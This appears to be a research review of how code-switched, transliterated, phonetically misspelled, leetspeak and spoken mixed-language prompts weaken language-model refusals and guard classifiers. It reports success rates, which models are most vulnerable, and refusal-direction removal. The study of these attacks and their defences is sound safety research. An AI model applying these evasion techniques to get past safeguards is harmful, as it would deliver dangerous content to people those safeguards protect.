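A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, keeps common words whole or nearly whole and breaks rare letter sequences into short fragments. The Hindi word for "weather" is often written online as "mausam", which a tokeniser may split into two fragments. A rarer spelling such as "mousum" might become three or four, each of which also occurs in unrelated words. The model then has to infer the word from the fragments and their context.

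Two things can go wrong. The model may recover enough of the meaning to answer a request it would have refused in the usual spelling, because safety training taught it to refuse requests in familiar spellings and the fragments produce a different pattern inside the model. Or it may not recover the meaning at all and write about something else.

Phonetic misspelling, which is common in text messages, can have the first effect. In Hindi-English prompts, it raised the success rate on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 (8B) above that of ordinary mixing, and the answers mostly stayed on topic. In a few examples from Llama 3, harmful words had much less influence on the answer once misspelling had split them up. This fits the explanation, but spellings that split into many fragments are also rare in training data, so either the splitting or the rarity could be the cause.

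Tokenisers split some native scripts, such as that of Amharic, into smaller pieces than Latin letters, so fragmentation can also favour the Latin version of a text. Akinode and colleagues found that among African languages in Latin script, those with more training text drew fewer harmful answers and fewer deflections. Amharic, the only language in their benchmark with another script, did not fit the pattern. For a language like Amharic, Latin letters could make a prompt easier for a model to process, provided the model was trained on the language in that form.

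### A retest on ten open models

*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) is the closest retest of the Arabic results. It covers ten Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It uses 200 AdvBench requests for each of three pairs: Arabic in its own script and in chat spelling, Hindi in its own script and in ITRANS (a Latin spelling with fixed rules), and English in normal spelling and in leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the answers. The table gives averages over the ten models.

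| Form of the request | Refusals (%) | Off-topic answers (%) | Unusable answers (%) | On-topic answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 93.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| Arabic chat spelling | 25.4 | 64.2 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Hindi script | 92.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Hindi in ITRANS | 31.8 | 57.5 | 2.1 | 8.7 |
| English | 98.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| English in leetspeak | 47.8 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

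Rewriting requests in another alphabet sharply reduced refusals, but off-topic text mostly replaced them, and on-topic answers hardly increased. A second judge checked the on-topic answers for specific, usable harmful content and found it in 116 of all 12,000 answers, or 1.0%. The highest rate for any model was 4.5% on rewritten requests and 5.0% on requests in their usual script, so the rewriting gave attackers almost no advantage.

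Counting every answer except a refusal as a success would have given a success rate of about 75% for Arabic chat spelling. That method can be misleading. Llama 3.1 (8B) refused only 9% of the ITRANS requests, which would count as 91% success, close to the 99% that *Minionese* reports for transliterated Hindi on the same model. But about two-thirds of its answers in Bin Safi's test were off topic or unusable.

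The leetspeak results support the tokenisation explanation. Unusual spelling alone halved the refusal rate, and a lack of English training text can't explain the drop, because these models handle English better than any other language.

Bin Safi also tested whether the models could read the rewritten requests. The test gave each model a request and four similar possible meanings, and determined its choice from the probabilities it assigned to the four answer letters. The model wrote no answer, so refusals could not affect the score. Qwen 3 (4B) picked the right meaning for 78.5% of the requests in Arabic chat spelling, but refused only 5% of them when asked to respond. Six of the 18 combinations of model and script failed a check on whether the model could handle the question format. In the other 12, the rate at which models identified the meaning was 22 to 80.5 percentage points higher than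 the rate at which they engaged with the request.

A model might have passed by matching sounds between the Latin spelling and the Arabic or Hindi options, so Bin Safi repeated the test with options in English. Scores fell to between 47.0% and 75.5%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. The fragments had made the meaning harder to recover but had not removed it, and the models mostly did not recover it unless the task required it.

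*Recoverable but Unused* therefore points to the same remedy as the 2024 GPT-4 experiment. When Bin Safi asked models to decode a request first and then respond to their own decoding, refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations, with the largest increases where the decoding was accurate. *Script Gap* (2025) describes a similar problem outside jailbreaks, in models that sort health messages by urgency. The models' written reasoning captured the symptoms in Indian-language messages typed in Latin letters, but their final decisions were less reliable than for native script, with an average loss of 8.6%.

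Bin Safi calculated a refusal direction from prompts in Arabic script and removed it from three Gemma models. This eliminated between 45% and 100% of their refusals of chat-spelling requests, while removing a random direction had no effect, so these refusals evidently depended on the same mechanism as refusals in Arabic script. On Llama 3.2 (3B), however, removing the Arabic-script direction eliminated at most 2% of the refusals, so that model must have refused through some other mechanism.

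Qwen 2.5 (7B) and Qwen 3 (8B) are the best pair for comparing generations because they are similar in size. Qwen 2.5 refused 12% of the requests in Arabic chat spelling, and Qwen 3 refused 14%. Both refused 24% in ITRANS, and refusals in leetspeak fell from 28% to 16%. These refusal rates show no progress in Qwen 3. On-topic answers to ITRANS requests did fall, from about 12% to 7%, but with 200 requests this could be chance.

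The Gemma models differ too much in size for the same comparison. In Arabic chat spelling, refusals rose with model size rather than generation: 4% for Gemma 2 (2B), 24% for Gemma 3 (4B), 42% for Gemma 2 (9B) and 74% for Gemma 3 (27B). The exception was the smallest model, Gemma 3 (1B), at 56%. All of its engaged answers were refusals, so it may refuse any text that looks strange.

The low rates of harmful content should be interpreted with some caution. Bin Safi cut answers off after 96 tokens, only a few sentences, although a check with 256 tokens found rates no higher than 4.0% for any model and script. Agreement between judges was also lowest on the two Latin spellings. The largest of these models is much smaller than the flagship models of late 2026, which may understand such text far better. Better understanding could lead to more refusals, as it did in the larger Gemma models, or to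 more compliance, as it did in GPT-4 when it engaged with transliterated Arabic.

### Bangla in Latin letters on newer models

More recent commercial models still respond less safely to transliterated prompts. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman et al., 2026) tested six models on 1,351 unsafe prompts in three forms: Bangla script, Latin letters, and Bangla with some words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu. Two judge models rated whether each response was appropriate, and a third settled disagreements. For the most serious requests, labelled "severe", only a refusal, a safe redirection or harm-reducing information counted as appropriate. The table gives the results on severe requests for five of the models.

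| Model | Bangla script (%) | Mixed with another language (%) | Latin letters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 81.6 |
| Command A+ | 83.2 | 79.0 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 80.4 | 76.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.0 | 75.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 68.3 | 62.5 | 51.9 |

Across all 1,351 prompts and six models, 78.3% of responses were appropriate when the prompts were in Bangla script, 77.0% when they were in mixed form and 68.0% when they were in Latin letters. Changing the alphabet lowered the share much more than mixing languages did. However, the team used a translation model to produce the Latin versions, and any words it garbled would add to the apparent effect.

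Not every inappropriate response was dangerous. GPT-4.1 mini responded inappropriately to about 44% of the harmful and severe prompts in Latin letters, but no model gave substantial help with more than 22% of such requests. Command A+'s inappropriate responses seem to reflect confusion more than unsafe behavior. It rarely complied with harmful requests in Latin letters, but its rate of appropriate responses to merely offensive prompts, which called for a useful answer, fell from 71.0% to 25.2%.

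Kabir and colleagues also asked the models to classify the prompts without answering them. The models labelled 47.0% of the unsafe prompts as safe in Bangla script and 63.4% in Latin letters. The unsafe group includes insults and provocative remarks, so these figures overstate how often the models missed a dangerous request. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 35.8% in Bangla script to 54.4% in Latin letters, while Gemma 4's barely changed, from 47.4% to 49.1%.

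Separate guard classifiers, which screen prompts before they reach a model, did not reliably do better. PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, let through 32.7% of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 60.4% in Latin letters. For IndicGuard, which specialises in Indian languages, the share rose from 30.3% to 62.9%. Llama Guard 3 let through slightly fewer in Latin letters (51.8%) than in Bangla script (57.3%), but more than half in both.

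## Speech, image and Spanish-language tests of newer models

On TukaBench's written mixed-language prompts, the jailbreak success rate more than halved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. Tests on speech, images and Spanish show less consistent progress. On code-switched speech, Alibaba's newer audio model resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor, while Google's newer open model did much worse than its own. The success rate of mixed-language requests for images shows no steady decline, and in a comparison that used English prompts, the overall success rate was almost the same against GPT-5 as against GPT-4o.

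### How the speech test worked

In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) turned JailbreakBench's harmful and harmless requests into speech. They translated the requests into German, Spanish, French and Italian, and GPT-4o then combined two language versions of each request, taking roughly half the words from each. Four of the ten language pairs included English, and in those the other language supplied the grammar. A speech program read the prompts aloud in a single synthetic voice, and a reviewer with native or near-native command of all five languages checked the text and the audio.

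The team tested nine models that accept spoken input. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are closed. The seven open models are Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni from Alibaba, Gemma 3n and Gemma 4 from Google, Voxtral from Mistral, and the research models SALMoNN and Audio Flamingo 3.

As in TukaBench, GPT-4.1 labelled the answers. Two native speakers checked 180 of the labels, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them 85% of the time. It almost never confused a refusal with a harmful answer. Most disagreements were about whether an answer was harmful or merely off topic. Agreement was lowest for German mixed with Italian, at 76.7%.

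### The effect of mixing languages in speech

The table gives averages over the nine models.

| Spoken prompt | Refusals (%) | Deflections (%) | Harmful answers (%) | Success among engaged answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| English and another language | 79.3 | 3.7 | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Two languages other than English | 69.8 | 9.3 | 20.9 | 23.1 |

Mixing English with another language made little difference, and it lowered the success rate on three of the nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mixing two languages other than English reduced refusals on eight of the nine. Part of that reduction may come from the absence of English rather than the mixing, because the baseline is a one-language average that includes English, in which the models were generally safest. A better baseline would be the average for the same two languages spoken separately.

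The harmless requests show that mixed speech was also harder to understand. The models carried out 70.9% of these requests in one language but only 55.7% when the speech mixed two languages other than English, and deflections rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. Confusion alone should have reduced the number of harmful answers, but that number rose. Ceccatelli and colleagues conclude that safety training fails, not comprehension. Partial comprehension could still contribute if a model understands enough of a request to answer it but misses the words that make it harmful.

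Attacks succeeded an average of 7.9% of the time against the two closed models and 21.3% against the seven open ones. A few weak open models account for most of this gap. Success rates against the open models ranged from 8.2% for Gemma 3n to 48.3% for Voxtral, and attacks succeeded less often against both Gemma 3n and Qwen3-Omni than against GPT-4o (11.1%).

Mixing languages had a larger relative effect on the closed models. The average attack success rate against them rose from 4.8% in one language to 12.4% in pairs without English, while the average for the open models rose from 19.7% to 23.4%. SALMoNN lowered the open models' average increase because the success rate against it fell from 24.8% to 10.7%. It could barely transcribe speech in a separate test and refused most harmless requests, so its results are weak evidence about safety. Without SALMoNN, the open models' average rises from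 18.9% to 25.5%, still a smaller relative increase than for the closed models.

The team also tested spoken requests with made-up words added. At the highest density of made-up words, the success rate reached 23.6% for single-language prompts and 25.5% for prompts that mixed two languages other than English. Unfamiliar sounds therefore weakened refusals even in single-language prompts, much as unusual spellings did in written ones.

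The team also tried a system prompt that told the models to work out an unclear request in plain English before answering. Harmful answers fell from 29.2% to 7.7% on Gemma 4 and from 48.3% to 21.8% on Voxtral. But on GPT-4o, refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 89.3%, slightly above its 88.2% refusal rate for harmful ones. A similar instruction had worked well for GPT-4 on transliterated Arabic, but that experiment included no harmless requests, so it couldn't show whether GPT-4 also refused more of them.

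### Two pairs of audio models

*SpeechJBB* tests two generations of Qwen and Gemma models on the same prompts with the same judge. It includes only one GPT model and one Gemini model, so it can't show whether the decline from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 extends to speech. The table averages over all 15 language settings.

| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Deflections (%) | Success among engaged answers (%) | Refusals of harmless requests (%) |
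|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 12.1 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni (30B) | 8.6 | 3.4 | 8.9 | 19.0 |
| Gemma 3n (E4B) | 8.2 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 45.6 |
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 29.2 | 4.8 | 30.7 | 15.5 |

The success rate fell by 29% from Qwen2.5-Omni to Qwen3-Omni. With 1,500 answers per model, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Greater caution explains little of it, since Qwen3-Omni refused hardly any more harmless requests than Qwen2.5-Omni. In TukaBench, by contrast, GPT-5.2 refused far more harmless requests than GPT-4o did.

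But Qwen improved least on the prompts with the highest risk. The success rate fell by 41% for prompts in one language, 33% for mixtures with English and 21% for mixtures without English. The comparison does not isolate the effect of generation, because Qwen3-Omni is also a much larger model, although it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time.

The two Gemma models are a better-matched pair because they belong to the same size class. The newer one gave harmful answers more than three times as often as Gemma 3n. Gemma 3n's rate was low partly because it often refused requests of any kind, including nearly half of the harmless ones. Some of those refusals may have been empty answers, since the judge counted these as refusals and Gemma 3n gave no answer to 91% of spoken maths problems in another test.

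Gemma 4 was slightly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Its refusal rate was 50 percentage points higher for harmful requests, compared with 44 points for Gemma 3n. An attacker would still succeed far more often against Gemma 4. On written prompts in TukaBench, larger models from the Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 generations had shown almost no difference.

### Hindi-English requests for images

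A similar rise appears in Google's image generators, but the evidence is much weaker. *Code-Mixed Phonetic Perturbations for Red-Teaming LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) tested three image generators on 110 harmful requests in English, in Hindi-English written in Latin letters, and in Hindi-English with the phonetic misspellings that had weakened refusals in its text tests. The requests covered gore, self-harm, religious and caste hatred, and toxic social media content.

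| Image generator | English (%) | Hindi-English (%) | Hindi-English with misspellings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-mini | 20 | 29 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 30 | 19 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro image model | 45 | 48 | 65 |

The success rate on Hindi-English requests was 19% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 48% for the Gemini 3 Pro image model, which Google calls Nano Banana Pro. The two models differ in tier as well as generation, because Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line and Pro its more capable one. Aswal and Jaiswal used the older model through Google's programming interface, where a separate filter screened its output, but used the newer one directly on the Gemini platform.

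That filter could account for the whole difference. Of the 110 Hindi-English requests, the older model refused 27 and the filter blocked another 58. Only 25 remained, and about 21 of those produced a harmful image. If all 58 blocked outputs were harmful, the success rate without the filter would have been:

(21 + 58) ÷ 110 = 72%

This figure is an upper limit, since the filter may have blocked some harmless images, but it is well above the newer model's 48%. The paper does not give a matching count of blocked outputs for the newer model.

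The filter also explains why mixing languages seemed to make the older model safer. The model itself refused fewer mixed-language requests than English ones (27 versus 34), but the filter blocked more of them (58 versus 39), which more than offset the drop in refusals. The jailbreak success rate against Gemini had also risen on written prompts in TukaBench, but those figures were too erratic to corroborate a rise here.

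Newer image generators may also look less safe because they understand more languages. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, translated a set of unsafe image prompts entirely into Chinese and ran seven generators with their external safety filters switched off. Two Stable Diffusion models produced no unsafe images because they could not read Chinese and returned damaged or unrelated pictures. For the same prompts in English, 28% and 20% of their images were unsafe. Three generators built on language models understood Chinese, and 18% to 24% of their images were unsafe.

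### Filters that screen image prompts

Some image services also screen the text of a request before generating anything, and mixed-language prompts can get past these filters. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) collected image prompts from students in Ghana, Nigeria and India, who were free to mix languages as they normally would. They ran the mixed prompts and their English translations through two text classifiers, Google's ShieldGemma and Perspective API. Of the prompts flagged in English, 39% passed ShieldGemma and 25% passed Perspective API in mixed form.

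The classifiers also flagged some mixed prompts that they had passed in English, including a request for a man holding "igiya", the Hausa word for rope. Overall, ShieldGemma flagged 5.5% of the prompts in English and 4.9% in mixed form, while Perspective API flagged 20.9% in English and 20.6% in mixed form. Mixing languages changed which prompts the classifiers flagged much more than how many. An attacker can still exploit this by trying several versions of a request until one passes.

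### Political images on three GPT models

*PC²* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on an attack that uses mixed-language prompts to get models to produce politically sensitive images of real public figures. The attack succeeded 86% of the time on GPT-4o, 68% on GPT-5 and 76% on GPT-5.1. A version with randomly chosen languages succeeded 28%, 25% and 32% of the time, respectively.

Neither series shows a steady decline. With 240 prompts, the differences in the second series could easily be due to chance. The larger drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in the first series is harder to attribute to chance, but the team had tuned part of the attack on GPT-4o, which may have inflated its success rate. All three chat models passed their requests to the same image generator, so the results compare the chat models and their filters, not successive image generators. None of the original English requests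 succeeded on any of the three models.

### English and Spanish prompts across two generations

The broadest comparison of successive commercial models used one set of prompts for two generations from four developers, but it did not test code-switching. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had 26 specialists write 363 pairs of harmful requests in English. Each pair used one attack strategy, first in text alone and then in text with an image. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, gave the same requests to a newer model from each developer, in English and in a human translation into Mexican Spanish.

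People rated every answer from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"). In the newer study, any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack. In the table, each arrow points from the older model to the newer one.

| Models | English, text only (%) | English, with image (%) | English, overall (%) | Spanish, overall, newer model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Sonnet 4.5 | 14.3 → 11.6 | 7.0 → 10.9 | 10.7 → 11.3 | 11.4 |
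| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 30.1 → 17.7 | 8.4 → 18.6 | 19.2 → 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31.9 → 30.5 | 45.4 → 31.9 | 38.6 → 31.2 | 35.6 |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 63.6 → 55.4 | 61.2 → 45.5 | 62.4 → 50.5 | 32.0 |

Ford and colleagues report that the GPT rate fell from 19.2% to 14.7%, but the second figure averages English and Spanish, while GPT-4o was tested only in English. In English alone, the rate fell to 18.1%. The same mismatch exaggerates the improvement in Mistral's Pixtral models, whose rate fell to 50.5% in English, compared with a published average of 41.2%. It understates the improvement for Qwen, whose rate fell to 31.2% in English, compared with a published average of 33.4%.

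GPT's overall success rate changed little because large changes on text and image requests partly offset each other. The rate fell by 41% on text-only requests, which fits the improvement on written prompts in TukaBench, but more than doubled on requests with an image. Claude's rates moved in the same directions by smaller amounts. Ford and colleagues suggest that Claude's almost unchanged overall rate, 10.7% and then 11.3%, may be a floor for simple one-message attacks. The separate figures give that reading little support, since they show a fall on text and a rise on images that happened to cancel out.

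Different people rated the two generations, with 17 raters in the first study and nine per language in the second, so a change of a point or two could reflect the raters rather than the models. But a generally stricter or more lenient panel would not explain why text and image results moved in opposite directions. Better image comprehension might have contributed to the rise in image results, but neither study reports how often a model misunderstood a request.

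Translating the requests into Spanish made attacks less successful on GPT-5 and Pixtral Large and made no difference on Claude. On Qwen Omni the success rate rose from 31.2% to 35.6%, but the statistical analysis of harm ratings was also consistent with no real change. Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English and Qwen Omni was the most vulnerable in Spanish, so testing only in English would have misidentified the riskiest model for Spanish speakers. Uniformly lenient Spanish-speaking raters could not have produced this change in ranking.

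The effect of Spanish also depended on the kind of attack. Role-play lost the most effectiveness, while harmful images with innocuous captions became more effective. Ford and colleagues attribute this to safety training that teaches models to recognise persuasive tricks in English but not in Spanish. But a model that failed to recognise a trick in Spanish should be easier to fool in that language. Translation may be a simpler explanation. The translators put the prompts directly into Spanish without adapting them to Mexican culture, so an elaborate role-play could lose some of its persuasiveness while an image stayed the same.

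## Scale, multilingual safety data or targeted fixes

GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to written mixed-language prompts less than half as often as GPT-4o. Outside tests can measure this drop but can't show what caused it, because a developer may change a model's size, training data and safety training all at once. Three explanations are plausible, and each predicts a different pattern.

If scale explains any decline, larger models should be safer than smaller ones from the same family and generation, especially in languages the smaller ones barely understand. But better comprehension can also help an attacker, since a model that used to deflect a request may now answer it. If safety data in more languages explains the decline, success rates should fall mainly in those languages and their close relatives, regardless of model size. If developers have mostly made targeted fixes, by training on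 known attacks or filtering them out, success rates should fall for published prompts but not for new ones of similar difficulty.

### Scale

Size comparisons are most informative within one generation of one family, because those models probably received similar safety training. Yoo and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models gave fewer harmful answers to mixed-language prompts. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested two pairs of models on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set. Each model received the requests in ten languages, one language at a time, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives average rates of harmful answers for languages with large, moderate and small amounts of training text.

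| Model | English, Spanish, German, Chinese (%) | Arabic, Turkish, Korean (%) | Bengali, Swahili, Telugu (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 10.8 | 36.0 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 11.0 | 21.8 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 14.1 | 20.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 3.8 | 8.8 | 30.2 |

The larger Llama was safer in the languages with less training text but no safer in the first group. In English it gave harmful answers more than twice as often as the smaller one (13.5% against 6.0%). *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) reports the same pattern with different prompts. Across six European languages with less training text, including Latvian and Slovenian, the smaller Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers 18.5% of the time and the larger 4.4%. In English the rates were 0.6% for the smaller model and 3.3% for the larger. Claude Haiku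 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.8 differed in a similar way on the JailbreakBench requests in TukaBench.

Qwen improved most in the languages it already handled well, where the rate fell by 73%, compared with 17% in the last group. In Swahili the rate rose from 17.0% to 39.5%. This is consistent with the larger model understanding and answering more requests, but Atil and colleagues do not report how many answers were invalid, so deflections can't be separated from refusals. They also had no Swahili speaker to check the judge's labels. On AdvBench, Swahili was again the exception, with the rate rising from 36.2% to 44.8%, while in Bengali it fell from 27.7% to 1.5%.

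A relatively small model can be safe in many languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested a 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS, which gave harmful answers to no more than 2% of requests in any of 12 European languages, while the larger Llama 3.1 (70B) reached 7.4% in Slovenian. The GPT-OSS model almost always replied with the same short refusal in English, whatever the language of the request.

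Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked a broader question, whether safety scores merely track general ability. They took the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning and found the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. A model's value on that combination is its capabilities score. They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety test:

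capabilities correlation = rank correlation between the capabilities score and the safety score

A correlation near 1 between safety scores and general ability means that the safety test mostly measures ability. The correlation was 0.79 for one popular test of how well answers match human preferences. For resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, it was −0.31, −0.43 and −0.28, so more capable models resisted slightly less well. Resistance correlated more weakly with training compute, between −0.09 and −0.23. With so few models, values around −0.3 could be due to chance, and the developers in the sample put different amounts of effort into safety. The results are therefore better evidence that ability alone does not improve resistance than that it reduces it.

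Atil and colleagues report a correlation of −0.70 between a model's general accuracy in a language and its rate of harmful answers there, so greater ability went with greater safety. This seems to contradict Ren and colleagues, but they studied elaborate jailbreaks in English, while the correlation is for plain requests in ten languages. A model must understand a plain request to recognise it as harmful, whereas an elaborate jailbreak may also depend on the model following complicated instructions. When Atil and colleagues added such jailbreaks, the languages with the most training text became relatively more vulnerable. Mixed-language prompts without added instructions are closer to plain requests, so comprehension should help safety more than it harms it. However, the correlation doesn't prove that comprehension is the cause, because languages with more ordinary training text probably have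 more safety data too.

### Safety data in more languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested the effect of multilingual safety data directly. They built a training set of 34,668 examples, divided equally among 12 European languages. Each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, here the refusal over the harmful answer.

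They started from versions of Llama 3.1 in which other developers had disabled refusals by removing the refusal direction. They trained these models on different selections of languages and tested each model on 1,400 held-out requests per language. Two guard classifiers labelled the answers, and GPT-4o-mini decided when they disagreed. The table gives average attack success rates. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the others are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

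| Safety training | 8B, high-resource (%) | 8B, other (%) | 70B, high-resource (%) | 70B, other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals disabled) | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| English only | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
| All except English | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| All twelve languages | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

The 70B results support the data explanation. Training in all twelve languages cut the rate in the less-resourced ones to 0.77%, compared with 9.06% after training in English alone. In Slovenian the rates were 1.5% and 19.8%. The comparison is not quite fair, since the full set contains twelve times as many examples as the English one. But training on the six high-resource languages, with six times as many examples as English alone, still left a rate of 5.18%, so extra examples in those languages helped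 less than examples in the less-resourced languages themselves.

The 8B model showed the opposite pattern, with attacks in the less-resourced languages succeeding more often after training in all twelve languages (5.98%) than after training in English alone (3.29%). The paper's text describes the balanced set as the safest for both models, but in its figures that set has the highest overall average attack success of the four for the 8B model. English-only training may have worked better in the less-resourced languages because it made the small model answer in English more often, and a small model may refuse more readily in English than in Slovenian. After that training, the share of answers in the language of the question dropped by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

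The team also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. For seven of the other eleven languages, training in English produced a lower success rate than training in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, the rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. Latvian training was much less effective in English, where the rate was 35.0%. Training carried over better to related languages, as the data explanation predicts. After training in Czech, the rate was 3.9% in Polish and 18.8% in Latvian. After training in Spanish, it was 1.9% in Portuguese and 23.8% in Latvian.

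English safety examples therefore transfer well to other languages, at least European ones. In languages absent from the training data, fewer than 3,000 of them cut the 70B model's rate from 68.7% to 9.1%. However, removing the refusal direction may leave much of a model's original safety training in place. The English examples may have reactivated multilingual refusals that Meta had already taught the model, which would make transfer look stronger than it is in a model with no earlier safety training.

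Other experiments find less transfer. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) compared its training method with a version that used only high-resource languages. The restricted version did worse on both safety benchmarks with both models. The paper concludes that what a model learns from high-resource languages does not reliably transfer to other languages unless training includes examples in them.

Safety data can also change why an attack fails. In *AfriGuard* (2026), small models often gave no harmful help in African languages because their answers were poor. After fine-tuning on examples in those languages, they refused properly or redirected the user instead. This change lowers only the success rate among engaged answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o differed in a similar way in TukaBench, although better comprehension could produce the same pattern.

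Adding a language without safety data can make a model less safe. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites work by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning on harmless text in new or invented languages weakened safety training. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) found a similar effect in Korean after harmless multilingual fine-tuning. With SafeGrad, a modified training method, the rate of unsafe answers was 8.4 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, but still 4.4 points higher than in the original model. Developers could therefore make a new generation less safe in some languages while improving its general ability in them.

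The GPT results give little support to the idea that safety data aimed at African languages caused the decline. On TukaBench's newly written requests, attack success fell about as much in English as in the code-switched versions between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so better general safety training or greater caution could explain both drops.

### A refusal direction shared across languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, offer a reason why training in one language can help in others. They calculated a refusal direction from harmful and harmless English prompts. They then removed it while the model processed 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages:

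new activations = activations − (activations · r) r

Here r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and the dot product measures how far the activations point along it. Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance in every language. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai worked just as well, raising compliance close to or above 90% in the other languages in which the models had been safe. Adding a direction lowered compliance. On Gemma 2 (9B), the English direction cut it to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

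If one mechanism produces refusals in all these languages, translated requests must get through for some other reason. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 (8B) complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to models separating harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form tight, distant clusters and near 0 when they overlap. Llama scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German.

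However, the score does not predict which of the other languages are unsafe. Llama's score for Yoruba was 0.32, well above its score for German, yet Llama complied with only 3.5% of the German requests. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact cluster that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones, but a score that needs this exception is weak evidence for the explanation.

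*Minionese* found that the harm pattern in languages with little text was almost unrelated to the English one, while Wang and colleagues describe directions that are roughly parallel across languages. The choice of languages may explain part of the conflict, since Yoruba is the only one of the 14 in which the models were so unsafe. The choice of prompts may explain more, because Wang and colleagues discarded harmful prompts that the model was not already inclined to refuse when they calculated the directions, which would make the directions look more alike.

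If languages share a refusal mechanism, a developer wouldn't have to teach refusal from scratch in each one. The model would mainly have to learn to recognise harm in the new language and connect it to the existing refusal direction. That would help explain why a few thousand English examples were so effective. A shared mechanism would also make the explanations harder to tell apart, because better English safety training or better general comprehension could improve refusal in languages for which the developer added no safety data. Wang and colleagues did not extend the experiment to mixed-language prompts.

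### Training on mixed and transliterated text

No published study appears to have trained a chat model to refuse harmful code-switched requests and then measured the effect. *Lost in the Mix* (2025) trained one on harmless code-switched text. Before this training, replacing nouns in English test questions with Arabic, Chinese, French or German ones lowered the accuracy of the model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, by up to 11 percentage points. Fine-tuning it on about 14,600 examples made from TED talk transcripts restored part of the lost accuracy. Whether such training also makes a model safer depends on whether the model refuses the harmful requests it newly understands.

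The best evidence on mixed-language safety data comes from BanglaShield, a small classifier that sorts prompts into safe, offensive, harmful and severe. Kabir and colleagues trained it on 7,172 prompts in each of three forms: Bangla script, Latin letters, and Bangla with about 40% of the words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu. They also trained versions on a single form. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the four categories, where 100 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a category's prompts that the classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that category that are correct.

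| Training prompts | Tested in Bangla script | Tested on mixed prompts | Tested in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Latin letters | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

Training on Bangla script carried over fairly well to mixed prompts but hardly at all to Bangla written in Latin letters. If chat models learn similarly, ordinary multilingual safety data should protect better against code-switching than against transliteration. The chat models' responses in the same study fit this pattern.

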